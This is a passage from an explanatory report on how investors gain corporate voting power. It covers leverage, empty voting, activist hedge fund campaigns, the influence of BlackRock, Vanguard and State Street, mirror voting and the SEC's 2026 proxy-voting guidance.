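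Cheap votes can also give control to someone who would run the company worse, as Grossman and Hart (1987) show in *One Share/One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control*. Suppose a company is worth 100 under its present managers but would be worth only 80 under a rival, who would also take private benefits of 5. If every share has one vote, the rival must pay at least 51 for a 51% stake that would be worth only about 46 to them, including the private benefits, so they would lose money. But if all the votes belong to a class of shares with only 10% of the profits, the rival can buy that class for a little over 10 and get something worth 13, while the other shareholders lose 18.

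### Borrowed money and borrowed votes

Borrowing is simpler and open to almost any wealthy investor. American rules generally let investors borrow up to half the price of shares bought through a broker, so an investor with $300 million can buy $600 million of shares and receive all their votes. If the shares then lose a third of their value, they are worth $400 million, and only $100 million of that belongs to the investor. That is 25% of the shares' value, the usual minimum. Below it, the broker demands more cash or sells the shares. An investor can therefore lose the votes because of a market fall that has nothing to do with the company.

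An investor can also hold votes with almost no financial stake in the company. The law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black named this "empty voting" in 2006. One of their examples is Perry Capital, a hedge fund that owned shares in King Pharmaceuticals in 2004. Mylan Laboratories had agreed to buy King at a high price, and some of Mylan's shareholders objected. Perry bought about 9.9% of Mylan and used derivatives, contracts whose value depends on a share price, to pass the gains and losses on those shares to others. It could then vote for the merger and profit on its King shares even if Mylan had overpaid. The companies abandoned the deal before a vote.

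Another method is to borrow shares shortly before the record date, vote them, and return them. If the lender charged 0.5% a year, borrowing 5% of the $6 billion company for a week would cost less than $30,000. The borrower would normally also have to post collateral worth slightly more than the shares, about $300 million, but would get it back when the loan ended. Lenders can recall their shares before an important vote, and American rules restrict brokers from lending shares just so that someone can vote them. Empty voting is therefore hard to do on a large scale, even though the fee is small.

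### Other people's savings

A wealthy investor can also become an asset manager. If an investor starts a fund with $50 million and raises $950 million from others, the fund can buy $1 billion of shares, and the investor usually decides how to vote all of them. Someone who has grown rich by trading has an advantage in raising this money, because a record of high returns attracts clients.

The table compares what an investor would need for 51% of the votes in the $6 billion company. Except in the second row, it assumes that the investor can buy at $60 a share, and it leaves out price impact.

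| Route | Investor's own money | Votes per dollar, compared with buying outright |
|---|---|---|
| Buying outright | $3.06 billion | 1 |
| Buying outright at a 41.6% premium | $4.33 billion | 0.7 |
| Borrowing half the price | $1.53 billion | 2 |
| A pyramid of three companies | $796 million | 3.8 |
| Owning only shares with ten votes each | $566 million | 5.4 |
| A fund in which the investor supplies 5% of the money | $153 million | 20 |

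Empty voting does not fit in the table because the investor may tie up a lot of money while risking very little of it.

Investors can also combine these methods. Someone who borrows half the cost of the top stake in the pyramid needs only $398 million of their own money, but they could lose control of the whole chain if the stake's value falls by a third.

Client money gives an investor the most votes per dollar of their own, but it comes with the most obligations. The manager has a legal duty to act in the clients' interests, and clients who dislike the results can usually withdraw their money, though some funds make them wait. An investor may not need a majority of the shares to control the company. A 20% stake costs $1.2 billion at the market price, and if a fund's founder supplied 5% of its money, the founder's share of that purchase would be $60 million and clients would supply the rest.

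## How do activist funds win with small stakes?

A fund that wants to change a company seldom buys close to 20% of it. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) covers 1,059 cases from 2001 to 2006 in which an American hedge fund pressed a company for changes. In the median case the fund's stake peaked at 9.1%, and only one fund in twenty went above 31.5%. Yet the funds got all or part of what they asked for about two thirds of the time.

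A hedge fund is a private fund for institutions and wealthy clients. Its managers typically earn 2% of the assets each year plus 20% of the profits, so they gain a lot if a target's shares rise. Mutual funds generally have to spread their money widely and repay clients at short notice. A hedge fund can put much of its money into a few companies, borrow more, and make clients wait two years or longer to withdraw. According to *Governance by Persuasion*, an activist hedge fund also plans its campaign before it buys, whereas other institutions usually object to something at a company they already own.

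### From the first purchase to a public fight

The typical target in the study by Brav and colleagues was profitable but had a low share price relative to the book value of its assets. It paid out less to shareholders than similar companies and paid its chief executive more. Few targets were very large, since even a small stake in a giant company is expensive. The targets' shares were easy to trade, which helps a fund buy quickly, and institutions owned an unusually large percentage of them, which helps if the fund later needs votes.

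The fund buys quietly until it owns more than 5% of a company's shares, and then has to file a Schedule 13D that states its purpose. In 48% of the cases, the fund wrote only that the shares were undervalued or that it could help management raise their value, and it never went beyond talking. In the rest, it made specific demands, often several at once. In 15% of all cases the fund wanted a more independent or representative board, in 14% a sale of the company or its main assets, and in about 6% a new chief executive or chairman. A fund can also start a campaign with less than 5%, as Carl Icahn did at Time Warner in 2005 with 2.6%.

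Most funds begin with private talks. MLF Investments disclosed a 5.8% stake in Alloy, a marketing and retail company, in November 2003. It suggested splitting off the merchandise business and offered to help. A year later Alloy gave the fund's founder a board seat, and in May 2005 it announced the split.

Pirate Capital was harsher with James River Coal. Three months after disclosing a 7.9% stake, it sent the company a letter calling senior management "simply not up to the task" and demanding that the board consider a sale. A month later, the company hired Morgan Stanley to look for bidders, and its shares rose more than 10% that day. Pirate then asked for board seats and prepared proposals for the annual meeting. It dropped the proposals in August 2006 in return for three seats. Fewer than 30% of the cases involved such open hostility.

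If talks and letters fail, the fund can nominate its own directors. Companies set a deadline for nominations well before the annual meeting. Saffari's *2026 Proxy Season Review* observes that funds increasingly approach companies long before that deadline, which leaves more time to negotiate and makes resistance more expensive. Some campaigns stay private even after the fund nominates directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026), Garden Investments privately nominated directors at Fortune Brands and demanded a new plan for choosing the next chief executive. The company soon backed away from the candidate it had already announced and put a Garden employee on its board.

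A fund can also ask shareholders to withhold their votes from sitting directors without nominating rival candidates. H Partners did this at Harley-Davidson in 2025. The chief executive survived the vote but left in October.

### Why most campaigns end in a settlement

In a settlement, the company usually appoints one or more directors whom the fund likes, and the fund withdraws its candidates. Activists won 183 board seats at American companies in 2025, 163 of them through settlements, according to Diligent Market Intelligence's *Shareholder Activism Annual Review 2026* (2026). The same firm's *M&A and AI Shape Shareholder Activism in 2026* (Stoyanov, 2026) reports that settlements produced 84 of 85 seats in the first half of 2026.

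The fund has financial reasons to settle. If its campaign raises the value of a $6 billion company by 7%, a 5% stake gains only $21 million, but the fund pays the full cost of the campaign. It must also hold its shares during a public fight, which is risky when the market may fall. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Fewer Campaigns, but Much to Observe from the 2025 Proxy Season* (2025) gives this risk as one reason activists held back during the tariff turmoil of spring 2025.

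In a contested vote, directors risk losing their seats in public, whereas in a settlement they have a say in who joins them. Campaigns that went to a vote in 2025 also cost American companies an average of $7.24 million, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *As Activism Becomes a Year-Round Sport*. Activists won at least one seat in 6 of that year's 15 contested elections and in 5 of 18 in 2024, so neither side could be confident of winning.

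Votes have also become harder to predict since 2022, when American rules introduced the universal proxy card, which lists both sides' candidates. Before then, each side's card listed its own candidates, and a shareholder voting by proxy usually had to choose one card or the other.

Suppose a company has three seats to fill, and the board and a fund each put up three candidates. Holders of 40% of the votes want all the board's candidates, and holders of 25% want all the fund's. The other 35% want two of the board's candidates and one of the fund's. Under the old system, the fund would get no seats if this last group used the board's card and all three if it used the fund's. With a universal card, the group can vote for the three people it wants, and the fund wins one seat. Its winning candidate gets 60%, ahead of the board's weakest candidate with 40%, and its other two get 25% each.

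It has therefore become easier for activists to win a single seat but much harder to win a majority of the board. Kai Liekefett and Derek Zaba, lawyers who defend companies against activists, write in Diligent's review that no fight for control had succeeded in the three years since the change. Elliott Management, one of the largest activist funds, sought four board seats at the oil refiner Phillips 66 in 2025 and won two of them in a shareholder vote.

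### Engine No. 1 and ExxonMobil

The best-known victory with a tiny stake came before the universal proxy card was introduced. In December 2020, a new investment fund called Engine No. 1 began a campaign at ExxonMobil with about 0.02% of the shares, worth around $40 million.

Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon needed a credible plan for the world's shift away from fossil fuels. It also argued that Exxon had spent heavily on projects with poor returns and had too few outside directors who knew the energy business, so even an investor who cared only about profit could support the campaign. Exxon's loss of more than $22 billion in 2020 also helped the campaign.

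The fund nominated four candidates for Exxon's twelve-member board, with support from large public pension funds in California and New York. Exxon added new directors of its own choosing and promoted a new low-carbon business, but three of the fund's candidates won seats in May 2021. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together held about a fifth of the shares. As Hunter (2026) recounts in *SEC’s Closed Climate Probe Has Lessons for Asset Managers*, all three managers backed some of the fund's candidates. BlackRock voted for three and the other two managers for two each. The head of Ceres, a nonprofit that had rallied investors, later told BlackRock in an email that its votes had "helped to change the course of history". The SEC published the email in a 2026 report on the vote.

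Exxon's later conduct makes it hard to accept that the new directors changed its strategy. In January 2022 the company announced a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, but this left out the fuel its customers burn, which causes most of the emissions. It also kept expanding in oil and gas, and in 2024 it completed its purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, a shale producer, for about $60 billion. Three directors out of twelve cannot set a company's strategy, and Exxon might have adopted its emissions target without them. The strong rise in its share price in 2022 is also weak evidence of the new directors' effect, since oil prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine.

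Exxon has also made another such defeat less likely. Diligent's review describes a program that lets Exxon's individual shareholders have their shares voted automatically as the board recommends, including in director elections. Shareholders can leave the program or override any vote. Andrew Freedman and Kenneth Mantel, lawyers who advise activists, object that these shareholders commit their votes before they know what they will be voting on.

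### Funds that buy together

Engine No. 1 won over investors who already owned the shares. An activist may also have allies who buy in at about the same time, a pattern known as a wolf pack. If six funds each buy 4% of a company, together they hold 24%, but none has reached the 5% disclosure threshold. American disclosure rules count funds that agree to act together as a single holder, but not funds that make similar decisions independently. In about 22% of the cases that Brav and colleagues studied, several funds filed a Schedule 13D jointly, and in others funds acted in parallel without forming an official group.

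The other funds have a reason to join early because anyone who guesses that a filing is coming can buy before it pushes up the price. Brav and colleagues found that prices and trading volume began to rise up to ten days before the filing. Other funds following the activist would produce this pattern, but the activist's own last purchases could too.

Coffee and Palia (2016), in *The Wolf at the Door*, argue that wolf packs allow activists to get around the poison pill, a defense that punishes an investor whose stake passes a set limit. But a pack without an agreement is less dependable than a single holder with the same votes, because its members can sell as soon as the price jumps, which may leave the activist with few allies in the election.

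### Do the targets become more valuable?

Large shareholders have more reason to support an activist whose campaigns tend to raise companies' value. Researchers usually measure this effect by the abnormal return, the change in a share's price beyond what the market or similar shares would predict. Brav and colleagues found an average abnormal return of about 7% between 20 trading days before the Schedule 13D filing and 20 days after it, and the gain did not reverse over the next year. Returns were highest when funds pushed for a sale of the company. Demands about governance, such as removing takeover defenses or cutting executive pay, had no statistically clear effect on the price. Chief executives' pay fell by about $1 million on average in the following year, and their turnover rose by almost 10 percentage points.

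Critics say that activists raise the share price at the expense of the company's future, for example by making it pay out cash that it should have invested. Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015), in *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, followed targets for five years and found no evidence that early gains came at the cost of later performance, even where the activist had pressed the company to invest less. They also found no evidence of a "pump and dump" pattern, in which the shares would do badly after the activist sold.

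deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2018), in *Long-term economic consequences of hedge fund activist interventions*, questioned how earlier researchers had calculated their averages. Suppose nine companies worth $20 million each gain 10%, and one worth $2 billion loses 1%. The average company gains 8.9%, but the shareholders as a whole lose $2 million. deHaan and colleagues studied 1,964 campaigns from 1994 to 2011 and found that something similar had happened. The average company had an abnormal return of 5.9% over about two years, but this came mainly from the smallest fifth of the targets, which were worth only $22 million on average. The other four fifths returned −1.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So was the overall return when the researchers weighted each company by its value.

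Almost all the long-term gains came from the 19% of activist targets that another company later bought. Their value-weighted return was 26.4%. Much of this is probably the premium buyers pay in any takeover, and some may have come at the expense of the buyers' shareholders.

Several earlier studies had also found that targets became more profitable. deHaan and colleagues trace this to unusual trends in profits before the activists arrived. If a company's profits have just dipped, for instance, they may recover whoever owns the shares. When the researchers compared targets with companies that had a similar recent trend, the improvement disappeared. They found no evidence of harm either. Long-term returns are hard to measure precisely, so their results don't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

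Coffee and Palia are more worried about investment. They reviewed the evidence and concluded that activism appears to cause severe cuts in research and development, both at targets and at other companies that fear being next. deHaan and colleagues found no consistent change in this spending at targets, which weakens the claim about targets. Their method cannot rule out cuts at other companies, because the targets would look normal if the comparison companies were also cutting research out of fear. Wachtell Lipton's *Hedge Fund Activism and Long-Term Firm Value* (2015) praises a study by Martijn Cremers and others which found that activism more likely destroys long-term value, but the firm earns part of its income by defending companies against activists.

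A large shareholder therefore has reason to support some campaigns, especially those likely to end in a sale at a high price, but not activists in general.

### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Published counts of activist campaigns differ widely. Lazard's *Annual Review of Shareholder Activism 2025* (2026) counted 297 worldwide in 2025, while Barclays's *2025 Review of Shareholder Activism* (Rossman, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) counted 255. Both totals were records. For the first half of 2026, Lazard counted 184, its busiest half-year, and Barclays counted 136, up from 130 a year earlier. Diligent, which includes many smaller demands, found 579 American companies under public pressure in 2025, slightly fewer than the year before.

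Excluding exempt solicitations, the count in *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026) shows that campaigns at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, rose from about 26 in the first half of 2024 to about 37 in the first half of 2026. In an exempt solicitation, a shareholder publicly urges others to vote a certain way without collecting their proxies. These made up 93% of the campaigns in 2024 and 61% in 2026. With them included, the total fell from 376 to 95, which seems to contradict the evidence above. The SEC restricted exempt solicitations from smaller shareholders in January 2026, which probably explains part of the drop.

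Nearly all of the remaining campaigns were proxy contests. Of the 36 contests in the first half of 2026, 32 sought only some of the board seats. Just two were at companies in the S&P 500, the index of the largest American companies.

Even the richest activists hold small stakes in large companies. Rossman and colleagues report that Elliott put a record $19 billion into 18 campaigns in 2025, or just over $1 billion each. By Diligent's figures, Elliott's average target was worth $49.4 billion, which suggests a typical stake of around 2%. Elliott gained 19 board seats that year.

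Chief executives often leave after an activist campaign. Rossman and colleagues counted 32 in the United States who resigned in 2025 within a year of a campaign, and Diligent, using a broader definition, counted 49. Some would have left anyway, since activists tend to choose companies already in trouble.

### Winning over the larger holders

Activists have recently won little support from the largest shareholders. *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025) reports Diligent's finding that in 2025 Vanguard voted for 8.6% of activists' candidates at Russell 3000 companies, State Street for 11% and BlackRock for 14%. Only one campaign that year had the support of all three.

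Activists probably won so many seats in the same year because boards settle when they expect their large shareholders to side with the activist, and fight when they expect those shareholders to back the board. If so, the candidates who reach a vote are mostly those with weaker support, and the voting figures understate how often the three managers' opinions help an activist.

Other institutions can also decide the outcome, and they judge each case separately. ION Analytics' *Activist campaigns at highest level this decade amid abundance of targets* gives two examples from 2025. Two Seas Capital argued that Core Scientific, a data center company, could profit more from the demand for AI computing by staying independent, and led shareholders in voting down its sale to CoreWeave. HoldCo Asset Management similarly objected to the price that Fifth Third was paying for Comerica, another bank, but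 97% of Comerica's shareholders approved the deal.

Suppose a fund owns 5% of a company, the three big index managers own 20%, and everyone votes. If the three managers support the board, the fund's candidate needs 60% of the remaining votes to beat a director. If they support the fund, the candidate needs only a third. If the managers stay with the board, doubling the fund's stake to 10% lowers the required share only to 57%, and the extra shares would cost $300 million in a $6 billion company. An activist's power therefore comes mostly from persuading larger holders, or from convincing the board that it could persuade them.

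## How much power do BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have?

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are nearly always among the larger shareholders an activist has to win over. *Big Three Power, and Why It Matters* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2022) estimates that their median stakes in S&P 500 companies at the end of 2021 were 7.7% for BlackRock, 9.7% for Vanguard and 4.5% for State Street. These add up to 21.9%, compared with 7.1% in 2000 and 13.2% in 2010.

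A single investor with 21.9% of a company would often have working control of it. Three managers with 21.9% between them may have comparable control, depending on how similarly they vote and what they want.

### Why the published figures differ

Other estimates range from 10% to more than 25%, mostly because they measure different things. The 10% cited by Barbara Novick, then BlackRock's vice chairman, was the three managers' share of all the world's listed companies in 2017. Her colleague Matthew Mallow cited 17% of the American market in 2018, a figure that covered every manager's index funds but left out the actively managed funds that the three also run. Goswami puts the three's share of the whole American market at roughly 20% in late 2025. That is consistent with a somewhat higher figure for the S&P 500, because the three hold a smaller share of small companies than of large ones.

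Illian, who works for the investment manager United Church Funds, puts the three firms' share of the S&P 500 at only 15% to 16% and gives no method. This is probably too low. Illian also puts BlackRock and Vanguard's combined share at about 12% in 2021, whereas Bebchuk and Hirst's figures for the two add up to 17.4%.

The highest numbers measure votes cast instead of shares held. The three managers vote nearly all their shares, and many other investors don't. Suppose the three hold 22 million of a company's 100 million shares. If the other shareholders vote 73% of their 78 million shares, the average Bebchuk and Hirst found for 2008 to 2017, they cast 57 million votes. The three then cast 22 million of 79 million votes, or 28%. Bebchuk and Hirst's direct estimate for 2021 is 27.5%, although the introduction to their article gives 24.9%.

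Even professional investors often skip votes. In *Optional Shareholder Voting*, Iliev and Lowry (2026) studied a group of institutional managers that includes hedge funds and firms investing for wealthy families, and found that only 44% voted on executive pay.

### The worry about too much power

In 2018 the law professor John Coates warned that "a dozen or fewer people", those who decide how the largest asset managers vote, would soon control most public companies. He called this the "problem of twelve". According to *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026), the complaint was mainly about accountability. Nobody elects these people, they work largely in private, and most of the savers whose money gives them their power have never heard of them.

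Jan Fichtner, Eelke Heemskerk and Javier Garcia-Bernardo had found a year earlier that the Big Three, if counted as one shareholder, would be the largest in 88% of S&P 500 companies. But they are separate firms, and adding up their stakes doesn't show whether they vote together.

*The Specter of the Giant Three* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) estimated that the three managers' share of S&P 500 votes could reach 40% in about twenty years. Between 2008 and 2017, the portion of these companies held by other investors shrank by 0.84% a year. If that trend continued, the three would hold 27.6% of the shares in 2028 and 33.4% in 2038. If other shareholders also kept voting 73% of their shares, the three would cast 34.3% of the votes in 2028 and 40.8% in 2038.

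The three managers' combined median stake at first grew at close to the predicted pace, from 19.5% in 2017 to 21.9% in 2021. Their share of votes cast grew more slowly than predicted, from 25.4% to 27.5% over the same four years, and was slightly lower in 2021 than in 2019. To reach 34.3% by 2028, it would have to grow about twice as fast as it did in those years. Goswami's rounded figure for 2025 doesn't suggest that holdings have grown faster since then, though it covers a different set of companies. The forecast also assumes that the managers keep the votes on all the shares they hold, but some of their clients have since begun to take those votes back.

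Novick and Mallow objected to the forecast and to the idea that the three firms have much power today. They argued that past growth is a poor guide to future growth, because several of the largest asset managers of 1990 and 2000 have since dropped out of the top ten. They also argued that the three do not coordinate their votes, that close votes are rare, and that proxy advisers also have a lot of influence. Novick pointed to evidence that a negative recommendation from ISS, the largest adviser, cuts support for a company's pay plan by 25%.

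Bebchuk and Hirst reply that ISS sways fewer votes than the three managers hold, and that the three tend to vote alike without any agreement to do so. Close votes may be rare, but they are more common in proxy contests, where a board seat or the company's whole strategy can depend on the result. Directors also dislike losing the support of a large group of shareholders, even in an advisory vote. If a board believes the three managers matter, it will try to please them before any vote.

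This last argument is persuasive, but it also implies that a board can ignore other shareholders if it expects the three managers to support it.

### The worry about too little effort

The three managers usually support the board. Illian reports how 19 asset managers voted on executive pay at American companies in the year to June 2025. Vanguard approved 97.6% of the pay plans, State Street 96.6% and BlackRock 94%. At the other extreme, the Swiss bank UBS approved 29% and the British manager Legal & General 9%. Stewart looked at all kinds of votes and found that the ten largest fund managers in the United States backed management more than the other 40 in the study.

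BlackRock's index-fund team voted on 154,110 proposals worldwide in the year to June 2026, according to the company's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026). The team followed management's recommendation on about 88% of them. It supported 88 of the 982 shareholder proposals, including just one of the 318 on climate, nature or a company's effects on people.

High support is weak evidence of neglect, since most proposals are routine and other shareholders approve most of them too. The managers' incentives are stronger evidence. Suppose an index manager holds 8% of a $6 billion company and charges its clients 0.04% a year, about the same as large American index funds. If the manager spends money on research, presses for a better board, and raises the company's value by 1%, its clients gain $4.8 million and its own fees rise by $1,920 a year.

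When one index fund manager's research helps improve a company, clients of rival funds that hold the same company also gain, without paying for the research. A manager that raised its fees to fund more of this work would lose customers to cheaper rivals. Vanguard belongs to its own funds, so it has no outside owners to enrich, but it also competes on low costs.

The managers spend about as little on oversight as this reasoning predicts. Hu and colleagues cite Bebchuk and Hirst's estimate that for every $1 billion BlackRock had invested in a company, it spent less than four working days and $5,000 a year on overseeing that company. Vanguard and State Street spent roughly half as much. In Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management* (2020), Bebchuk argues that the three managers largely ignore a company's poor performance unless an activist is already pressing for change.

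Bebchuk and Hirst think the managers also have reasons to be too friendly to executives. Companies are customers as well as investments, because they choose who runs their employees' retirement savings. A manager that tries to influence control of a company takes on extra legal duties, and one that uses its power openly may provoke a political backlash. Board diversity is a recent example. The three managers used to publicize their success in getting companies to make their boards more diverse. By 2026 all three had removed diversity from their voting policies, according to Weil's *The Big Three & ESG*.

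An index fund also cannot threaten to sell, because it has to hold every company in its index. This seems to weaken its votes. ECGI's *All shareholder votes are not created equal* summarizes research which found that directors are more than twice as likely to leave the board after an actively managed fund votes against them as after an index fund does. It attributes the difference to directors' worry about what an active fund might do next.

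The law professor Dorothy Lund argued in *The Case Against Passive Shareholder Voting* (2017) that index funds generally should not vote, because their poorly informed votes distort the results and leaving the decision to investors who chose the company would produce better outcomes. In *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets*, Macey (2026) similarly blames index funds for a decline in corporate accountability.

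BlackRock responds partly that it does more than its critics acknowledge. Its index-fund team of more than 60 people held 2,642 meetings with 2,018 companies in the year to June 2026. But there are also roughly 2,500 proposals per team member, so most votes must come from applying a general policy. BlackRock also says that a company's managers and board are responsible for setting strategy, which implies that an index investor should normally defer to them. BlackRock does not nominate directors, file shareholder proposals or announce its votes in advance.

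Some academics argue that the managers have good reason to oversee companies well, because good oversight attracts new clients, even a tiny fee on an enormous stake adds up, and a manager with stakes in thousands of companies can use what it learns at all of them. Bebchuk and Hirst reply to the first argument that better oversight gives savers no reason to choose one index fund over another, since every fund that tracks the index earns the same gain. The third argument is stronger for general rules than for decisions about a single company. A policy that boards should have a majority of independent directors takes little work to write and applies everywhere, whereas judging whether one company has the right chief executive takes much more work and helps only there.

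The two worries can both be true, because the three managers may have a great deal of power over questions they can settle with one rule for every company, but use very little of it on questions that require studying a single business closely.

### Does index ownership change companies?

Companies with many index-fund shareholders differ from others in size and history, so simply comparing the two groups cannot show how index funds affect companies. Researchers have looked for a cleaner test in the Russell indexes. Each year, the 1,000 largest American companies go into the Russell 1000 and the next 2,000 into the Russell 2000. Funds that track the Russell 2000 have more money relative to the total value of its companies than Russell 1000 funds do, so they own a larger percentage of each one. A company just below the cutoff should therefore have more index-fund ownership than a nearly identical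 company just above it. If the two then develop differently, index funds may be the cause.

*Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners* (2016), by Ian Appel, Todd Gormley and Donald Keim, used this cutoff and found that more index ownership led to more independent directors, fewer takeover defenses and more equal voting rights. *Do Index Funds Monitor?* (2022), by Davidson Heath and three co-authors, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that index funds opposed management less often than active funds did on contentious questions, and that companies with more index ownership had less independent boards and a weaker link between pay and performance. It found no sign that the funds made up for this in private talks.

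Researchers using the same cutoff reach opposite conclusions about board independence largely because they differ on which companies to treat as nearly identical. Russell assigns companies to its indexes by total market value but then weights them by the shares that are free to trade. Researchers who use those weights to find the companies closest to the cutoff tend to pick Russell 1000 companies with unusually few freely traded shares. These companies already differed from the ones they are compared with before Russell sorted them.

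A larger check, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, November 2026), used AI agents to reanalyze 324 papers that rely on 13 natural experiments, including the Russell indexes. In a multiverse analysis, researchers repeat a calculation under every reasonable combination of choices, such as which years to include and how to define the outcome. Gao and Xiao ran 62,409 versions. They could reproduce only 42% of the main results that claimed an effect in a particular direction. On average, 25% of the versions agreed with the published claim and were statistically significant by a loose standard. The estimates pointed in the published direction 68% of the time.

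The sample included 37 such claims from the Russell experiment, but these averages cover all 13 experiments, and many of the Russell papers study questions other than governance. Studies that compare cases on either side of a cutoff, as many Russell papers do, held up better than studies that compare changes over time in two groups. A true effect can also lose significance when a different choice adds noise. Still, the reanalysis is a good reason not to rely on any single Russell study. The evidence that index funds support management more than other investors do is fairly strong because it comes directly from voting records, but the evidence about how these funds change companies is much weaker.

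### Splitting up the vote

The three managers have begun to divide their votes between separate teams, under pressure from politicians and lawsuits, including a Texas suit that Vanguard has settled. The 2026 voting season was the first in which all three had teams that set policy, met companies and voted independently. This has made little difference so far. Advisers at Innisfree, which helps companies win shareholder votes, write on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the teams often vote the same way. The division can also be very uneven. BlackRock has one team for index funds and another for active funds, but index strategies hold more than 90% of its clients' shares.

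Clients can also take over some of the voting. Vanguard (2026) reports that 507,000 investors had chosen a voting policy by July 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier. Their holdings grew from $9 billion to $151.3 billion, which is still under 4% of the roughly $4 trillion eligible. Investors holding more than a quarter of that money kept the funds' own voting policy.

| Policy chosen by Vanguard's participants in 2026 | Share of participating money |
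|---|---|
| Vote as the company's board recommends | 38% |
| Vote as the funds' own policy directs | 28% |
| Egan-Jones policy focused on wealth | 22% |
| Glass Lewis policy focused on environmental and social issues | 12% |
| Mirror the votes of other shareholders | 1% |

Vanguard will extend the program to all its American stock index funds in 2027, and investors have already picked policies for another $120 billion. If they keep choosing in these proportions, boards will lose little support. Hu and colleagues cite research finding that if everyone in Vanguard's index funds had voted like the participants in 2024, two shareholder proposals that passed would have failed.

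BlackRock's program is larger because it began with institutions such as pension funds. Clients used it for $923 billion of shares in June 2026, up from $530 billion four years earlier. But BlackRock's index business grew slightly faster, so the proportion of its index shares under client control fell from 10.8% to 10.5%.

Individual savers in these programs have less say than ordinary shareholders, because they only pick a policy from a short list, which someone else then applies to thousands of votes. Some of the managers' influence therefore passes to the proxy advisers who write the policies, and some to company boards.

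### Mirror voting

Under mirror voting, an index fund casts its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. If 60% of the other votes favor a proposal, the fund votes 60% of its shares for it and 40% against. A bill in Congress, the INDEX Act, would require the largest index managers to do this unless their investors give other instructions.

Hu and colleagues calculated how American shareholder votes from 2005 to 2025 would have turned out if index funds had copied the other shareholders. In the June 2026 draft of their paper, only 12 of 644,954 results changed. But the method nearly guaranteed this finding. They assumed that index funds had originally voted in the same proportions as the meeting as a whole, so copying the other shareholders barely changed the funds' votes.

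In their example, shareholders cast 10 million votes on a director, and 55% are in favor. If index funds cast 3 million of those votes and split them like everyone else, mirroring changes nothing. But if 90% of the index funds' votes were in favor, only 40% of the other shareholders' votes were, and mirroring would reverse the result. Hu and colleagues are more cautious in a revised version of the paper, which counts votes differently. They estimate that mirroring would have changed less than half a percent of results, and perhaps much less. Half a percent of the original sample would be about 3,200 results.

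Mirroring isn't neutral either, because not voting sometimes has the same effect as voting no. Atkinson and Macey (2026), in *Mirroring the Market*, give the example of a company with 100 shares, half of them held by an index fund. Another shareholder votes one share in favor of a proposal, and the remaining 49 shares aren't voted. The index fund mirrors that single vote by voting all 50 of its shares in favor. The proposal now has 51% of all the shares, enough to approve a merger, even though only one share outside the fund was voted for it. Atkinson and Macey want index funds to mirror absences and abstentions as well, which would sometimes mean leaving shares unvoted.

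### Who gains when index funds don't vote?

On December 1, 2026, the SEC told investment managers that voting, which many had treated as a duty, is optional. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* allows an adviser and a client with a passive strategy to agree that the adviser will not vote, will only vote "abstain", or will vote only on certain matters. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, reports that the guidance also accepts mirror voting and letting investors choose. The adviser must disclose the arrangement fully and get the client's informed consent. For an index fund, the client is the fund itself, so its board can agree on behalf of millions of savers.

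The effect depends on how a company counts votes and on whether the index funds stay away or attend and abstain. In the earlier example of a company with 100 million shares, the three managers hold 22 million and other shareholders cast 57 million votes, all yes or no. The table shows the percentage of those 57 million votes that a proposal needs to pass.

| What the three managers do | Majority of votes cast | Majority of shares present | Majority of all shares |
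|---|---|---|---|
| Vote yes | 31% | 31% | 49% |
| Vote no | 69% | 69% | 88% |
| Mirror the other votes | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| Vote "abstain" | 50% | 69% | 88% |
| Stay away | 50% | 50% | 88% |

If the three managers stopped voting, activists would gain most clearly in contests for board seats, which depend on the votes cast. Suppose an activist fund owns 5 million shares and the managers would have backed the board. If the managers vote, the fund needs 66% of the other shareholders' votes to win a seat. If they stay away or abstain, it needs 45%. In 2025 each of the three supported no more than 14% of activists' candidates, so without their votes boards would probably lose some seats and settle with activists more often.

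The same withdrawal would make mergers easier to block, because unvoted shares count against them. Opponents need 29 million votes to stop a merger if the three managers vote for it, but only 7 million if the managers don't vote. A hedge fund with 7% of the company could then block a merger on its own. In practice, the company would work hard to get more shareholders to vote, and it might ask index managers to keep voting on mergers, which the SEC's guidance also allows.

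Under Delaware's default rule for ordinary proposals, attending a meeting but abstaining has the same effect as voting no. A manager that always abstained to stay neutral would therefore in effect vote against every such proposal, whether it came from the board or a shareholder.

Abstaining still helps a meeting reach its quorum. The June draft by Hu and colleagues estimated that one meeting in ten would fall short of a quorum if index funds took no part. The later version, which the SEC cites, puts the figure at about 3%.

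When the three managers don't vote, each remaining vote counts for more of the total, 39% more in this example. Shareholders who already have big blocks gain the most, such as a founder or an investor who has spent a trading fortune on shares. A holder of 20 million shares would go from 25% of the votes cast to 35% without buying any more. Mirror voting can produce a similar gain, since each vote the holder casts also moves some of the index funds' votes. *House of Mirrors* (Lund and Talley, 2026) studies how investors might respond. If index funds copy whoever votes, shares become more valuable to an investor who wants to decide the result.

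## How can a large holder sway managers without a vote?

A shareholder who never votes can still put pressure on managers by selling shares, or by being likely to sell. Economists call this "exit", as distinct from "voice", which means trying to change a company from the inside by voting or talking. The economist Albert Hirschman drew the distinction in 1970.

### How selling puts pressure on managers

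Suppose a trader owns 5% of a company with 100 million shares priced at $60 each. The chief executive owns a million shares, which she plans to sell within a year. She wants the company to buy another business, mainly because she would enjoy running a larger company, and that enjoyment is worth $3 million to her. The purchase would cut the value of each share to $54, but most investors wouldn't realize it for several years. She could sell her shares at $60 before then, so she would gain from the purchase.

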